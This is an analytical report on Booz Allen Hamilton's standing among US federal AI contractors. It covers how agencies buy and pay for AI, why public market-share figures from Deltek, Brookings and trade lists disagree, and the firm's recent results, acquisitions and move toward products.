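# Booz Allen Hamilton's position among US federal AI contractors

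## Booz Allen, its rivals and how agencies buy AI

Booz Allen Hamilton is a technology and consulting firm in McLean, Virginia. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the securities regulator, lists revenue of $11.2 billion for the year to March 31, 2026, about 98% of it from US federal contracts. The firm employs about 31,500 people, roughly 77% of whom hold security clearances. Defense customers supplied 54% of revenue, intelligence agencies 17%, and civilian agencies and a small commercial business the other 29%. The firm counts about 400 active AI projects and calls itself the federal government's largest AI provider. It builds autonomous systems, command-and-control software and equipment for soldiers for the military. It discloses little about its intelligence work beyond listing AI, cyber defense and cloud computing as fields. TBR's *Agentic AI Becomes a Federal Priority,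 Reshaping the IT Services Value Chain*, a note from a market-research firm, mentions two kinds of civilian work: a Booz Allen platform that automates regulatory approvals, and AI tools that speed up claims processing in federal health programs.

### What the rivals sell

TBR groups Booz Allen with Leidos, SAIC, CACI and Accenture Federal Services as systems integrators, companies that earn their money mainly from staff who design, connect and run systems, often using other firms' products. Leidos is the largest of the publicly traded companies in this group, with $17.2 billion in revenue in 2025 and 50,000 employees, according to *2026 Top 100* (2026), an annual list from the trade publication Washington Technology. Its work ranges from air traffic control to military health. SAIC is smaller, with $1.9 billion in revenue in the second quarter of fiscal year 2027 (Smith, 2026, *SAIC Posts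 $1.9B in Q2 FY 2027 Revenue*). CACI works mostly for defense and intelligence agencies. Accenture Federal is the US government arm of the consulting company Accenture. According to TBR, it sells AI and data work to the tax, Social Security and veterans' agencies, among others.

Palantir and Anduril are product companies, which develop software or hardware at their own expense and sell licenses or units. Palantir sells software that combines data from across an organization so that staff and AI models can work with it. Anduril sells drones, sensors and other autonomous systems, along with Lattice, the software that links and directs them.

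None of these firms fits its type perfectly. Booz Allen now describes itself as a technology company that builds products, and its products include Vellox, a suite of AI-based cyber defense tools. But it also reports that substantially all of its revenue comes from services, that nearly all of its operating margin comes from its own staff's labor, and that the business does not depend materially on its patents. By those measures, it is an integrator that also has some products. Leidos builds uncrewed ships, and CACI sells electronic-warfare and counter-drone equipment. SAIC and Accenture Federal are closer to the pure type, though TBR sees both, along with CACI, introducing automation tools meant to reduce agencies' dependence on people. Accenture Federal expects strong orders for Agentforce for Public Sector, a contact-center product built on Salesforce's software.

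The product companies also do integration. Palantir stations engineers with its customers to fit its software to their work, and Anduril connects other makers' sensors and vehicles to its Lattice software.

These companies also partner with one another. Booz Allen says it often teams up with companies it bids against elsewhere. Subcontractors performed the work behind 26% of its revenue last year, and it earned 6% of its revenue as a subcontractor itself. It partners with Shield AI, which makes software for flying drones and competes with Anduril. TBR reports that integrators are building or deepening partnerships with Palantir to prepare agencies' data for AI. An agency may therefore be paying for both Booz Allen and Palantir on the same program.

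### One order, from award to payment

Booz Allen Hamilton gets most of its work through contract vehicles, which are pre-negotiated agreements, usually with several firms, under which agencies place individual orders. Last year it earned about 84% of its revenue from 2,426 such orders, none worth more than about 4% of the total. Washington Technology lists both Booz Allen and Leidos as holders of two government-wide vehicles, Alliant 2 and OASIS+, so the two firms can bid for the same orders.

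The appeal is speed. Booz Allen says it usually takes less than a month to go from recognizing a need to placing an order, but Department of Veterans Affairs officials said an ordinary contract can take two years to award, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). That review of how agencies buy AI, by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, also describes a drawback of using existing contracts. Disaster-relief officials used one to meet a deadline, then found that its terms did not let them require testing after the award.

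In a hypothetical example, ten firms hold a contract vehicle with a ceiling of $5 billion, the most the government could ever spend through it. The government has so far promised them almost nothing. A benefits agency then asks the ten firms for bids on a system that reads claim forms, and Firm A wins the order. It runs for one year at $10 million, and the agency may buy up to four more years at the same annual price. The order's ceiling, also called its potential value, is therefore $50 million.

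Firm A is now the prime contractor, the firm that deals directly with the government. It hires Firm B, a software company, as its subcontractor for $2 million a year. The agency obligates, or commits, $6 million on the day of the award, because Congress has so far given it only part of its annual budget, and another $4 million in the spring. As Firm A does the work, it records revenue and sends monthly invoices. The agency pays Firm A, which pays Firm B. The agency buys the second year and obligates another $10 million. Then its budget shrinks and it lets the remaining three years lapse.

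Firm A could truthfully have announced the order as a $50 million win, but the agency obligated $20 million. A record of prime contracts lists all $20 million under Firm A, although $4 million of it went to Firm B, which may not appear in that record. Crediting Firm A with the vehicle's $5 billion would mean counting money that ten firms share and that the government may never spend.

In July 2025, GAO reports, the Department of Defense (which the administration now calls the Department of War) signed agreements with four leading AI companies, with ceilings of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the department may spend. The agreements were "other transactions," which are generally exempt from federal procurement rules. Such deals attract firms that do not normally sell to the government, but GAO has warned that they can also reduce transparency and accountability.

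### Four ways to pay

Booz Allen Hamilton divides its contracts into three types, and the differences lie mostly in who bears the risk.

Booz Allen earned 59% of its revenue in its latest fiscal year from cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the agency repays the firm's allowable costs up to a ceiling and adds a fee. Another 22% came from time-and-materials contracts, under which the agency pays for materials and an agreed rate for each hour of labor. The firm loses money if its labor costs more than the agreed rate. The remaining 19% came from fixed-price contracts, under which the two sides agree on a sum in advance and the firm keeps any savings and absorbs any overrun. The agency may still be buying hours under a fixed-price contract, since one type commits the firm to a set amount of labor for a set price.

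Booz Allen's mix of contract types may change. The White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), an executive order of April 30, makes fixed-price contracts the default. Officials must justify any other kind in writing, and the agency's head or a delegate must approve those above $100 million at the Department of War, $25 million at Homeland Security and $10 million at most civilian agencies. Emergencies and early development of major systems are exempt from that approval. The order cites about $120 billion that agencies obligated on cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in fiscal 2024. Booz Allen gets 81% of its revenue from the contract types the order discourages, so it has a lot to renegotiate. The firm supports the change and expects better margins, but it has warned investors that it would have to cover cost overruns.

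The fourth way is to license software at a price per user, per machine or per unit of use. Legally this is often a fixed-price purchase, as when Homeland Security bought facial-matching software. The choice of unit can decide whether the agency can afford the software. GAO describes a proposal to charge the Army about $300,000 per vehicle per year for targeting software in a new combat vehicle, which would have come to more than $500 million a year. The Army turned it down. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, chose to pay by usage for its government-wide chatbot platform because it expects most employees to use it lightly.

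In a review of 13 purchases, too few to generalize from, GAO found that agencies mostly buy AI "as a service." Most of the licenses it saw were for software as a service, meaning a subscription to a program that the vendor hosts and updates. Product companies sell this way, so the finding is less favorable to integrators than the word "service" implies. Somewhat encouraging for integrators, officials running some of the most sophisticated systems told GAO that the quality of a vendor's services affected results more than the quality of its algorithms.

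### Headcount and licenses

Whether a firm sells labor or licenses matters because labor revenue grows with headcount. Suppose an integrator has 100 people on a claims-processing order, charges $200,000 a year for each and spends $180,000. The order brings in $20 million a year, of which $2 million is profit. To double that revenue, the integrator must find another 100 people, who will need clearances if the work is classified.

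A software firm might instead spend $10 million a year developing and maintaining a product for the same kind of work. Each agency would pay $2 million a year for it and cost the firm $200,000 a year to support. With five agencies, the firm would lose $1 million a year. With twenty, it would take in $40 million and keep $26 million after costs, with nearly the same staff. The software firm takes the larger risk at the start, but its later growth does not depend on hiring.

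Suppose AI then cuts the labor needed by 30% and the AI itself costs nothing. The integrator needs 70 people instead of 100. The agencies that license the software also cut the number of employees who use it by 30%.

| How the firm is paid | Revenue before | Profit before | Revenue after | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator, time-and-materials | $20.0m | $2.0m | $14.0m | $1.4m |
| Integrator, cost plus a fixed fee | $20.0m | $2.0m | $14.6m | $2.0m |
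| Integrator, fixed price | $20.0m | $2.0m | $20.0m | $7.4m |
| Software firm, flat fee per agency | $40.0m | $26.0m | $40.0m | $26.0m |
| Software firm, fee per user | $40.0m | $26.0m | $28.0m | $14.0m |

If the integrator is paid by the hour, it earns less when it becomes more efficient. With a fixed fee, it keeps its profit on the current work order, but the next negotiation starts from a lower cost. Under a fixed price, it keeps the whole saving, at least until the work order is rebid and a rival offers to do it for $15 million. This is one reason an integrator might welcome the executive order. The integrator can also move the 30 spare people to other work, if it has any. The software firm's revenue is safe only if its price does not depend on the number of users.

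Actual figures fit the first part of the example fairly well. Revenue per employee is about $356,000 at Booz Allen and $344,000 at Leidos, which is close for two firms of such different size (both figures include work done by subcontractors). Booz Allen's revenue and headcount also fell together last year, but this is not evidence for the second part of the example, because the company attributes the decline to slow government purchasing and a shutdown and does not mention AI as a cause.

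### Whose fiscal year?

The federal fiscal year ends on September 30 and Booz Allen's ends on March 31. Each is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so "fiscal 2026" means October 2025 to September 2026 in federal contract records and April 2025 to March 2026 in the company's accounts. The two periods overlap by only six months. The long government shutdown that began in October 2025 fell in the first quarter of the government's fiscal 2026 and the third quarter of Booz Allen's.

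Other firms' fiscal years differ too. Leidos ended its fiscal 2025 on January 1, 2026, while SAIC was reporting on the second quarter of its fiscal 2027 on September 1, 2026, a month before the government's fiscal 2027 began. Lists that compare firms therefore have to relabel some fiscal years. For example, Washington Technology lists Booz Allen's fiscal 2026 revenue of $11.2 billion as revenue for 2025.

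## What contract records show about market share

Public counts of federal contracts put Booz Allen at or near the top of the AI market, but none shows its share of that market. Most start from the Federal Procurement Data System, where agencies report their unclassified contracts. Each entry lists the prime contractor, the amount obligated, a code for the type of product or service, and a short description. Analysts usually identify AI contracts by searching the descriptions for keywords, so their estimates of the market's size depend a good deal on which keywords they choose.

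### Deltek's ranking

The ranking that Booz Allen cites comes from Deltek, which sells software and market research to government contractors. Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) puts AI obligations on prime contracts at $5.6 billion over those three fiscal years, in an analysis the company calls preliminary. Defense agencies accounted for $4.0 billion (72%) and civilian agencies for $1.6 billion.

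Booz Allen says Deltek's full report on the federal AI market ranks the company first by AI obligations over the same three years. It also quotes Deltek as crediting it with AI work for seven departments, the most of any top-ten contractor. Neither Booz Allen's announcement nor the public page for the newest edition, Deltek's *Inside the Federal AI Landscape, 2026-2028*, gives a dollar figure.

An older edition, Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Landscape, 2023* (2022), allows a guess at the leader's share. It reports that the ten largest AI contractors took $670 million in fiscal 2019–2021, or 37% of the total. Deltek's comments on that top ten mention Palantir, Raytheon, General Atomics, KBR, Tuknik Government Services and ECS Federal, an integrator that worked on the Pentagon's Project Maven. If the top ten still had 37% in 2022–2024, the leader's share would be between 3.7%, if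 all ten firms were the same size, and 37%, if the other nine were tiny. That is about $200 million to $2.1 billion over three years. So Booz Allen could be first with a small share of a fragmented market or first by a wide margin.

The size of the market is uncertain too. Deltek's totals have moved around a lot from one edition to the next:

| Fiscal years covered | AI obligations |
|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | about $1.8 billion |
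| 2020–2022 | $7.7 billion |
| 2021–2023 | $4.8 billion |
| 2022–2024 | $5.6 billion |

The first total follows from the top ten's 37%. The second comes from ExecutiveGov's *Federal Agencies Spent $7.7B on AI in Past 3 Fiscal Years*, a trade-press summary, and the third from Deltek. These totals can't all measure the same thing. If agencies obligated $1.8 billion in 2019–2021 and $7.7 billion in 2020–2022, they must have obligated at least $5.9 billion in fiscal 2022 alone, which is more than Deltek later found for 2022, 2023 and 2024 together. Either Deltek changed its rules between editions or agencies heavily revised their data, so differences between editions are weak evidence of growth.

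In Deltek's *Federal Cybersecurity Spending in FY 2025, So Far*, an analyst describes searching contract names and descriptions for keywords, then reading the descriptions to remove mistakes, and calls the results "admittedly not precise." Deltek's AI count has also been broad, with the 2019–2021 edition including augmented and virtual reality.

Spending through Alliant 2, the government-wide contract vehicle for information technology, gives some indirect support to Deltek's ranking of Booz Allen first. Deltek found that agencies bought more AI through Alliant 2 than through any other vehicle. Bloomberg Government's *Legacy IT Vendors Command Spots on New GSA Alliant 3 Contract* (2026) reports that Booz Allen has led all firms in Alliant 2 spending since fiscal 2018, followed by CACI and SAIC. Alliant 2 covers far more than AI, so this doesn't prove anything about Booz Allen's AI work. Booz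 Allen may keep its lead because it holds a place on the successor, Alliant 3, although so do Leidos and many others.

Deltek's dollar figure for Alliant 2 is harder to accept. It attributes $3.5 billion of AI obligations to that vehicle and another $1.0 billion to IAC MAC, a Defense Department vehicle for research and analysis. Deltek's *Small Business AI Spending FY 2022* (2025) attributes $1.97 billion to small businesses. Neither vehicle is among small businesses' top five, and the fifth carried only $18 million, so the three figures should barely overlap. Yet they add up to about $6.5 billion, well over the $5.6 billion total. At least one of them must be wrong or count something different.

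The count also ends on September 30, 2024, so it leaves out two later developments: the Pentagon's agreements with four leading AI companies and the Army's very large agreement with Palantir.

### Brookings and the $91.8 billion

In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, an article for the Brookings Institution think tank, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) identified 1,743 new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI." They used records compiled by the data company Leadership Connect. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion on these contracts, and the contracts' ceilings totaled $91.8 billion.

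Agencies had committed about 8% of what the contracts could pay. They will commit some of the rest later, since many of these contracts are new and may run for years. But Denford and colleagues also found that most of the potential value is in contracts that set the price order by order, and agencies may never place those orders.

A contract's ceiling can far exceed the money agencies have obligated. *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), the previous article in the Brookings series, counted 226 new contracts with ceilings of $15 million each and 25 with ceilings of $30 million each, all with nothing yet obligated. Their ceilings totaled about $4.1 billion, roughly 90% of the $4.6 billion in potential value the study found. The researchers suspected that officials had simply set the ceilings at the most they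 were allowed to sign for.

Counting ceilings also gives civilian agencies a very small share of the market. The Defense Department has $90.7 billion of the $91.8 billion, or about 99%, whereas Deltek's count of obligations gives defense 72%. Civilian agencies, including the tax and Social Security agencies that buy AI from Accenture Federal, therefore make up about 1% of the market by ceilings but more than a quarter by obligations.

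Defense contract ceilings rose from $4.3 billion in the 2024 study to $90.7 billion in the 2026 study, about 21 times as much. The article reports an increase of 1,605%, but its dollar figures imply about 2,000%. The newer study covers a longer period, which explains some of the rise. A few very large agreements could explain much of the rest, so the Pentagon is not necessarily using 21 times as much AI.

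*Federal AI Spending in 2026*, an article for IBM by Dawson, Denford and Desouza (2026), lists Palantir, MITRE (a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government), ECS Federal, Booz Allen and SAIC among the firms that dominate total contract value. The article gives no amounts and doesn't present the list as a ranking, so it supports only the claim that Booz Allen is one of the leaders. The rest of the market is fragmented, and 87% of vendors hold only one or two contracts.

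In the 2024 study, Palantir ranked first by potential value among new awards, despite having received none in the earlier years the study covered. Booz Allen tied for first by number of new awards, with four, alongside Leidos and EpiSys Science, a much smaller firm. Four is a very small number of awards for a joint leader, which is another reason not to rely on the ranking.

A search for two terms probably misses a lot of AI. A contract for "data analytics" or "autonomous navigation" may be entirely for AI without using the term. GAO found that agencies awarded new contracts for some of their AI, while in other cases industry brought AI to the agencies. If a vendor adds an AI tool to a help-desk contract signed in 2021, the description may still be "help desk." Integrators run many long contracts of this kind, so keyword searches may understate their AI work more than that of product companies.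 Searches can also overstate AI work, because they count the full value of a large contract that mentions AI once.

### The wider technology market

Washington Technology's Top 100 covers technology and professional services in general, so it doesn't have to define AI. According to *How we got our Top 100 numbers* (2026), the publication selects about 350 product and service codes, assigns subsidiaries and joint ventures to their parent companies, and ranks firms by prime contract obligations. The 2026 list covers the government's 2025 fiscal year.

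| Firm | Rank | Obligations | Defense | Civilian | Company's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leidos | 1 | $11.8bn | $4.5bn | $7.3bn | $17.2bn |
| Booz Allen | 2 | $9.3bn | $6.1bn | $3.2bn | $11.2bn |
| CACI | 6 | $5.7bn | $4.5bn | $1.2bn | $8.6bn |
| SAIC | 11 | $4.7bn | $2.4bn | $2.3bn | $7.3bn |

All 100 firms together had $162.4 billion, according to Washington Technology. Leidos had 7.3% of that and Booz Allen had 5.7%, so even the biggest contractors have only a small part of this wider market.

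Leidos leads overall because of its contracts with civilian agencies. In defense, Washington Technology credits Booz Allen with about a third more contract dollars than Leidos. If defense agencies buy most federal AI, as Deltek and Brookings both found, Booz Allen's defense business may be more relevant to its AI claim than its second place overall, though much of that business is ordinary engineering and consulting.

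The list leaves out subcontracts and nearly all intelligence work, and these omissions appear to affect the firms unequally. Booz Allen's obligations on the list equal 83% of its revenue, compared with 69% for Leidos, 67% for CACI and 64% for SAIC. These percentages are rough because obligations differ from revenue, the figures cover different years, and some revenue comes from outside the federal government. Still, the list probably understates CACI's size, because it excludes classified contracts and CACI does intelligence work.

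Contract records can understate a product company's sales because agencies often buy software through a reseller, which the record then lists as the prime contractor. Thirteen of the 100 firms on the list are resellers or distributors, and the largest is Carahsoft at No. 25. Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing company, joined the list this year at No. 82. Washington Technology attributes this to more agencies buying from Amazon directly and fewer going through integrators. That shift can raise Amazon's rank even if agencies use no more of its computing than before. The list is probably a poor guide to Anduril as well, because an order for drones would usually fall under an aircraft or weapons code rather than one for technology services.

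### Palantir's $10 billion

On July 31, 2025, the Army awarded Palantir an agreement with a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years. This one award will put Palantir near the top of any federal list that ranks firms by ceiling. It makes up about a quarter of the $38.3 billion that ExecutiveGov counts for the ten largest defense AI awards of fiscal 2025. People use the label "defense AI" loosely, and the same list includes a cybersecurity purchasing agreement and a Booz Allen order related to weapons of mass destruction.

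HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039*, a contract-database entry named after the agreement's number, shows that agencies had obligated $13.8 million, or about 0.14% of the ceiling, as of August 20, 2025. That was only three weeks after the award, so the figure doesn't indicate how much the Army will eventually spend. It does show how far apart a contract's ceiling and its obligations can be when someone compiles a ranking.

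Federal agencies obligated more than $970.5 million to Palantir in fiscal 2025, according to SamSearch's *US Army Awards Palantir $10 Billion Enterprise Agreement for Data Modernization*. This rough figure from a contracting website is about a tenth of the $9.3 billion obligated to Booz Allen that year on Washington Technology's list. However, the $10 billion ceiling on Palantir's Army agreement alone is higher than that Booz Allen total. If the Army spent the full $10 billion, it would spend an average of $1 billion a year, about what the whole government already obligates to Palantir.

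Much of the $10 billion isn't new business either. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* reports that the agreement combines 75 existing contracts, on some of which Palantir was a subcontractor. Suppose an integrator had been paying Palantir $5 million a year for software on an Army program. In contract records, that money would have counted toward the integrator's total. Once the Army orders the same software under the new agreement, the money counts toward Palantir's total instead.

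A keyword search could also miss the agreement, because the government's description, "Consolidated Enterprise Agreement for Palantir USG Inc's Commercial Solutions," doesn't mention AI. Going by the method they describe, Denford and colleagues would have left it out, so Palantir's place among their leading vendors would rest on other contracts. The record also gives the agreement an industry code for custom programming, which is part of the "professional, scientific and technical services" category that also covers consultants. Industry codes therefore don't help much to separate firms that sell software from firms that sell labor.

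Even obligation figures can be wrong if agencies enter the data incorrectly. Deltek's *Defense and Aerospace Contracting is Poised for Future Growth* reports that the State Department entered the ceiling of eight awards as money obligated. The department corrected the mistake in December 2025, which left about $70,800 in obligations. Data downloaded before the correction would include a large amount of spending that never took place.

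Palantir has a more solid lead in a much smaller category. The Pentagon can buy innovative commercial technology through a simplified procedure called a commercial solutions opening. Palantir won 40% of the unclassified money obligated this way in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). That was only $27 million, so the whole category came to about $68 million, less than 1% of what agencies obligated to Booz Allen. Most of Palantir's total came from one $19.6 million award for a program called Project Hydrant. Without it, Palantir's share would have been about 15%. The 40% figure is a sign that the Pentagon likes buying from Palantir this way, but it is a poor estimate of the company's share of military AI.

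### Booz Allen's $800 million

The only public dollar figure for Booz Allen's AI work comes from the company. On an earnings call in May 2025, chief executive Horacio Rozanski said its AI business had grown by more than 30% to about $800 million in the year to March 31, 2025. That was about 7% of the firm's revenue of $11.98 billion. Rozanski didn't explain what counts as AI business, which is hard to define at an integrator. If ten engineers spend a year cleaning an agency's data and two then build a model with it, the firm could reasonably report the work of two people or of twelve.

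The $800 million and Deltek's figure measure different things, so their ratio is not Booz Allen's market share. Deltek found $5.6 billion over three years, an average of about $1.9 billion a year, and $800 million is 43% of that average.

Deltek counted obligations on prime contracts, while Booz Allen reported revenue, which can include subcontracts, classified intelligence work and sales to businesses. If Booz Allen earned $100 million from AI for intelligence agencies, that money would be part of its $800 million but almost entirely missing from Deltek's total, so dividing the first figure by the second would overstate its share. Booz Allen's fiscal 2025 also overlaps with Deltek's three years by only six months. Deltek chose its contracts by its own rules, which may differ from Booz Allen's.

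A 43% share also looks too high. In Deltek's 2019–2021 edition, the top ten contractors together had 37%. Small businesses took about 35% of the money in 2022–2024, so a 43% share would have given Booz Allen around two-thirds of what went to larger firms. A mismatch between the two figures behind the estimate is the more likely explanation, though the market may have become that concentrated. A proper estimate would divide the AI obligations that Deltek credits to Booz Allen by the $5.6 billion total, but neither company has published the first number.

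## What company results and analysts show about the move to products

Booz Allen's revenue is falling, mainly because civilian agencies are buying less from it. The firm is responding by buying product businesses and taking on more fixed-price work, but it doesn't disclose how much it earns from products.

### The quarter to September 2026

Booz Allen's revenue for the quarter was $2.78 billion, 3.9% less than a year earlier, according to *Booz Allen (NYSE: BAH) raises EPS guidance as backlog reaches $41 billion* (Walen, 2026), which draws on the company's securities filing. Excluding billable expenses, which are subcontractor and other costs the firm passes on to clients, revenue fell only 0.8%, to $1.96 billion, so these expenses account for most of the decline. Booz Allen makes little profit on them, so losing them reduces its profit less than losing work done by its own staff would.

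The 0.8% may still make the firm's performance look better than it was. Booz Allen bought Defy Security, a cybersecurity company, in April and Ultra Mission Solutions, a defense technology business, in August. Neither was part of the company a year earlier, and Walen notes that the filing doesn't show how much of this year's revenue depends on acquisitions.

Profit is also hard to interpret. Adjusted earnings per share rose 18.1%, but adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, fell 3.4% to $313 million. The gain in earnings per share therefore came from items that EBITDA leaves out and from a smaller number of shares, so it doesn't show that products have made the business more profitable. Adjusted EBITDA was 11.3% of revenue, slightly higher than a year earlier. *Booz Allen Posts $2.8B in Q1 FY 2027 Revenue* (Edwards, 2026) reports adjusted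 EBITDA of $334 million for the previous quarter, which works out to about 11.9% of revenue.

Booz Allen expects revenue of $11.3 billion to $11.6 billion for the year to March 2027. It took in about $5.6 billion in the first half, so to meet that forecast, second-half revenue would have to be roughly 6% to 12% higher than a year earlier. That growth is easier to achieve because last year's second half included the government shutdown and this year's will include both acquisitions.

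### Civilian cuts and the consulting review

Booz Allen's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter to June, separates the two sides of the business:

| Customers | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | $2,001m | $2,028m | +1% |
| Civil and commercial | $923m | $772m | −16% |
| Total | $2,924m | $2,800m | −4% |

The civilian decline had been steeper, at about 28% in the last quarter of 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Booz Allen Hamilton Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Some of the apparent improvement may come from Defy Security's commercial customers. Chief executive Horacio Rozanski said on the July 2026 call that growth would come from national security, according to AllMind AI's *Q1 2027 Booz Allen Hamilton Holding Corp Earnings Call*. MarketBeat also describes national security demand as strong, citing a pipeline of potential contracts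 worth nearly $53 billion, up 12% in a year.

The civilian trouble came after the General Services Administration told agencies in early 2025 to review their contracts with large consulting firms, including Booz Allen, and justify the ones they wanted to keep. Agencies have since reviewed their wider contract portfolios too. Booz Allen says the reviews have led agencies to reduce or cancel some of its contracts and renegotiate prices on others, and that it expects more.

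The quarterly report doesn't quantify the losses, but the shutdown explains little of them. Matthew Calderone, then the firm's finance chief, estimated that the shutdown would cost about $50 million in revenue over the fiscal year, according to GovCon Wire. Booz Allen's revenue fell by almost $800 million that year. Most of the remaining decline must come from canceled or smaller contracts and from what the firm calls a slower procurement environment, but its accounts don't separate the two.

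The cuts at Booz Allen also do not show how much the government saved. An agency that cancels an order may hire another firm, use its own staff or drop the work, and only dropping the work is sure to save the full amount.

Booz Allen cut staff as contract work slowed. In October 2025 it had about 33,000 employees, and its customer-facing staff had shrunk by 10% in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Booz Allen Job Cuts Expand as Government Contract Work Slows* (2025). By June 2026 it had about 30,900 employees. It also planned to cut annual costs by $150 million. Not all such savings become profit, because 57% of revenue still comes from cost-reimbursement contracts, under which a firm that spends less also bills less.

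### Orders at Booz Allen, Leidos and SAIC

Investors watch the book-to-bill ratio, which is new orders divided by revenue, because a ratio above 1 means that a firm is winning work faster than it is using it up. On the latest figures for three of the integrators, Booz Allen looks far ahead:

| Firm | Quarter ended | Revenue | New orders | Book-to-bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen | end of September 2026 | $2.8bn | about $4.2bn | 1.5 |
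| Leidos | early July 2026 | $4.6bn | $4.9bn | 1.1 |
| SAIC | end of July 2026 | $1.9bn | $1.2bn | 0.6 |

Smith (2026) reported the Leidos figures in *Leidos Lifts 2026 Guidance After Q2 Revenue Climbs 7 Percent to $4.6B*, and also reported SAIC's figures.

This comparison is unfair to Leidos and SAIC because only Booz Allen's quarter in the table includes the end of the federal fiscal year. Much of the money Congress gives agencies expires on September 30, so they rush to place orders in the weeks before. Booz Allen's backlog rose from $38.3 billion in June 2025 to $40.2 billion in September, then fell to a little over $38 billion by December, in a quarter that also included the shutdown.

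In the year to September 2026, a period long enough to remove the seasonal effect, Booz Allen's backlog grew by about $0.7 billion while it recorded about $11 billion in revenue. That implies a book-to-bill ratio of about 1.07, though the acquisitions may have supplied some of the added backlog. The firm is replacing the work it completes but adding little beyond that. SAIC's ratio of 0.6 is weak even for a summer quarter, but a single quarter's ratio can depend heavily on the timing of one or two large awards, and SAIC raised its guidance at the same time.

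Much of Booz Allen's backlog may also never become revenue. Of the $39.5 billion total in June 2026, only $4.7 billion was funded. Another $10.2 billion was for orders that agencies had placed but not yet funded, and $24.6 billion, or 62%, was for options that they may never use. Booz Allen says slow purchasing and reductions in contract value have already made it harder to turn backlog into revenue.

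Revenue growth is a better basis for comparing Booz Allen with Leidos. Leidos's revenue rose 7% in its latest quarter, although that figure may include revenue from acquisitions, and its funded backlog rose 44%. Leidos depends more on civilian agencies than Booz Allen does, so the civilian cuts have not affected all integrators equally. The type of work probably matters, because an agency can postpone a consulting project more easily than it can stop running air traffic control or medical exams for veterans. But Leidos is also exposed, since the Department of Veterans Affairs has suspended incentive payments to all its disability-exam vendors for the rest of the year.

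This table leaves out Accenture and Anduril because Accenture includes its federal business in its wider results, and Anduril has grown as a private company, without the quarterly filings that listed firms must publish.

### What Booz Allen is buying and building

The firm's best-known products are in cybersecurity. In January 2026 it announced the general release of Vellox Reverser, an AI tool for countering malware. In July it added Vellox Ranger, which detects threats and is on sale to businesses as well as agencies (Edwards, 2026, *Booz Allen Adds Vellox Ranger to AI Cyber Defense Suite*). On an earnings call, management described "a high level of customer engagement" with its cyber products (transcript, *Booz Allen Hamilton Holding Corporation*). Engagement can mean trials and meetings, so it is weak evidence of sales.

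Booz Allen's largest step toward products is its purchase of Ultra Mission Solutions, which sells mission software, encryption products and computers for use in the field. Booz Allen paid $720 million and placed the business in its defense technology unit (Smith, 2026, *Booz Allen Closes $720M Ultra Mission Solutions Purchase*). The purchase gives the firm a product line more quickly than developing one would.

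Defy Security, which cost $235 million, is a less clear case. Booz Allen says Defy will help deliver cybersecurity "solutions, and products." But in its accounts, Booz Allen assigned all $86 million of the identifiable intangible assets to customer contracts and relationships, and none to software. Defy also came with about $310 million owed by customers and $292 million in payables and accrued expenses. Those large, nearly equal sums are what one would expect from a company that resells other firms' products. If Defy is mainly a reseller, the purchase gives Booz Allen more customers and products to sell, but little technology of its own.

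Booz Allen also invests in other companies. In June 2026 its stakes in two venture capital funds were worth $253 million, up from $178 million in March, and it had promised them another $247 million. It put $88 million into strategic investments that quarter, compared with $20 million into property, equipment and software. The $20 million excludes research that the firm counts as an ordinary expense. A venture stake can give Booz Allen an early look at a start-up's technology and a share of any gains, but it doesn't give the firm ownership of the product.

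The government is also pressing contractors to invest more of their own capital. An executive order of January 2026 allows the Secretary of War to identify underperforming defense contractors that pay dividends or buy back stock, including those that fail to invest enough of their own capital in production. Booz Allen spent $145 million on dividends and stock purchases in the June quarter, and it warns that the order could restrict both if the secretary identifies the company as underperforming.

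Fixed-price work also grew, from 18% of revenue in the June quarter of 2025 to 21% a year later. It includes nearly $100 million in new work on Thunderdome, a Pentagon network-security program. Because Booz Allen keeps any savings on fixed-price work, it can profit from a product without selling a license. But a fixed-price contract can also pay for ordinary labor, so the 21% is a poor measure of product sales.

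Booz Allen doesn't report product revenue separately. It divides revenue by contract type, customer type and whether it was the prime contractor. Software companies often collect a year's fee in advance and record it as deferred revenue until they have provided the service. Booz Allen had $27 million in deferred revenue in June 2026, about 1% of one quarter's sales, which may mean that its subscription revenue is still small. This is weak evidence at most, because the company could be billing for its products monthly and Ultra had not yet joined it.

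### Are product companies displacing integrators?

The case for displacement is that software can do work agencies used to buy by the hour, and that agencies increasingly buy that software directly from its maker. These two changes would affect an integrator very differently.

Suppose an agency pays an integrator $10 million a year, and $4 million of that goes to a software company for licenses. If the agency starts buying the licenses itself, the integrator's revenue falls by 40%, but it loses little profit because its own staff still bring in $6 million. If the software instead replaces half of the staff's work, they bring in only $3 million, which is a serious problem for the integrator.

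Booz Allen's September quarter looks more like the first case, since most of the lost revenue was billable expenses. The June quarter was worse because revenue excluding billable expenses fell by about $78 million, or 3.8%, so the firm was also losing work done by its own staff. Booz Allen blames slow purchasing, which led it to reduce headcount. That decline may have nearly stopped by September, or revenue from the Ultra acquisition may be hiding it.

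Booz Allen's losses are in civilian work, which is evidence against Palantir and Anduril displacing it as the main cause. Palantir's largest federal agreement is with the Army, and Anduril makes military equipment. If they were taking a lot of Booz Allen's work, its national security revenue should be shrinking, but it grew slightly. Palantir also sells to civilian agencies and may have won some work there. Still, a federal campaign against consulting contracts is a simpler explanation for the drop in civilian consulting, and Leidos's growth suggests that agencies are still paying integrators.

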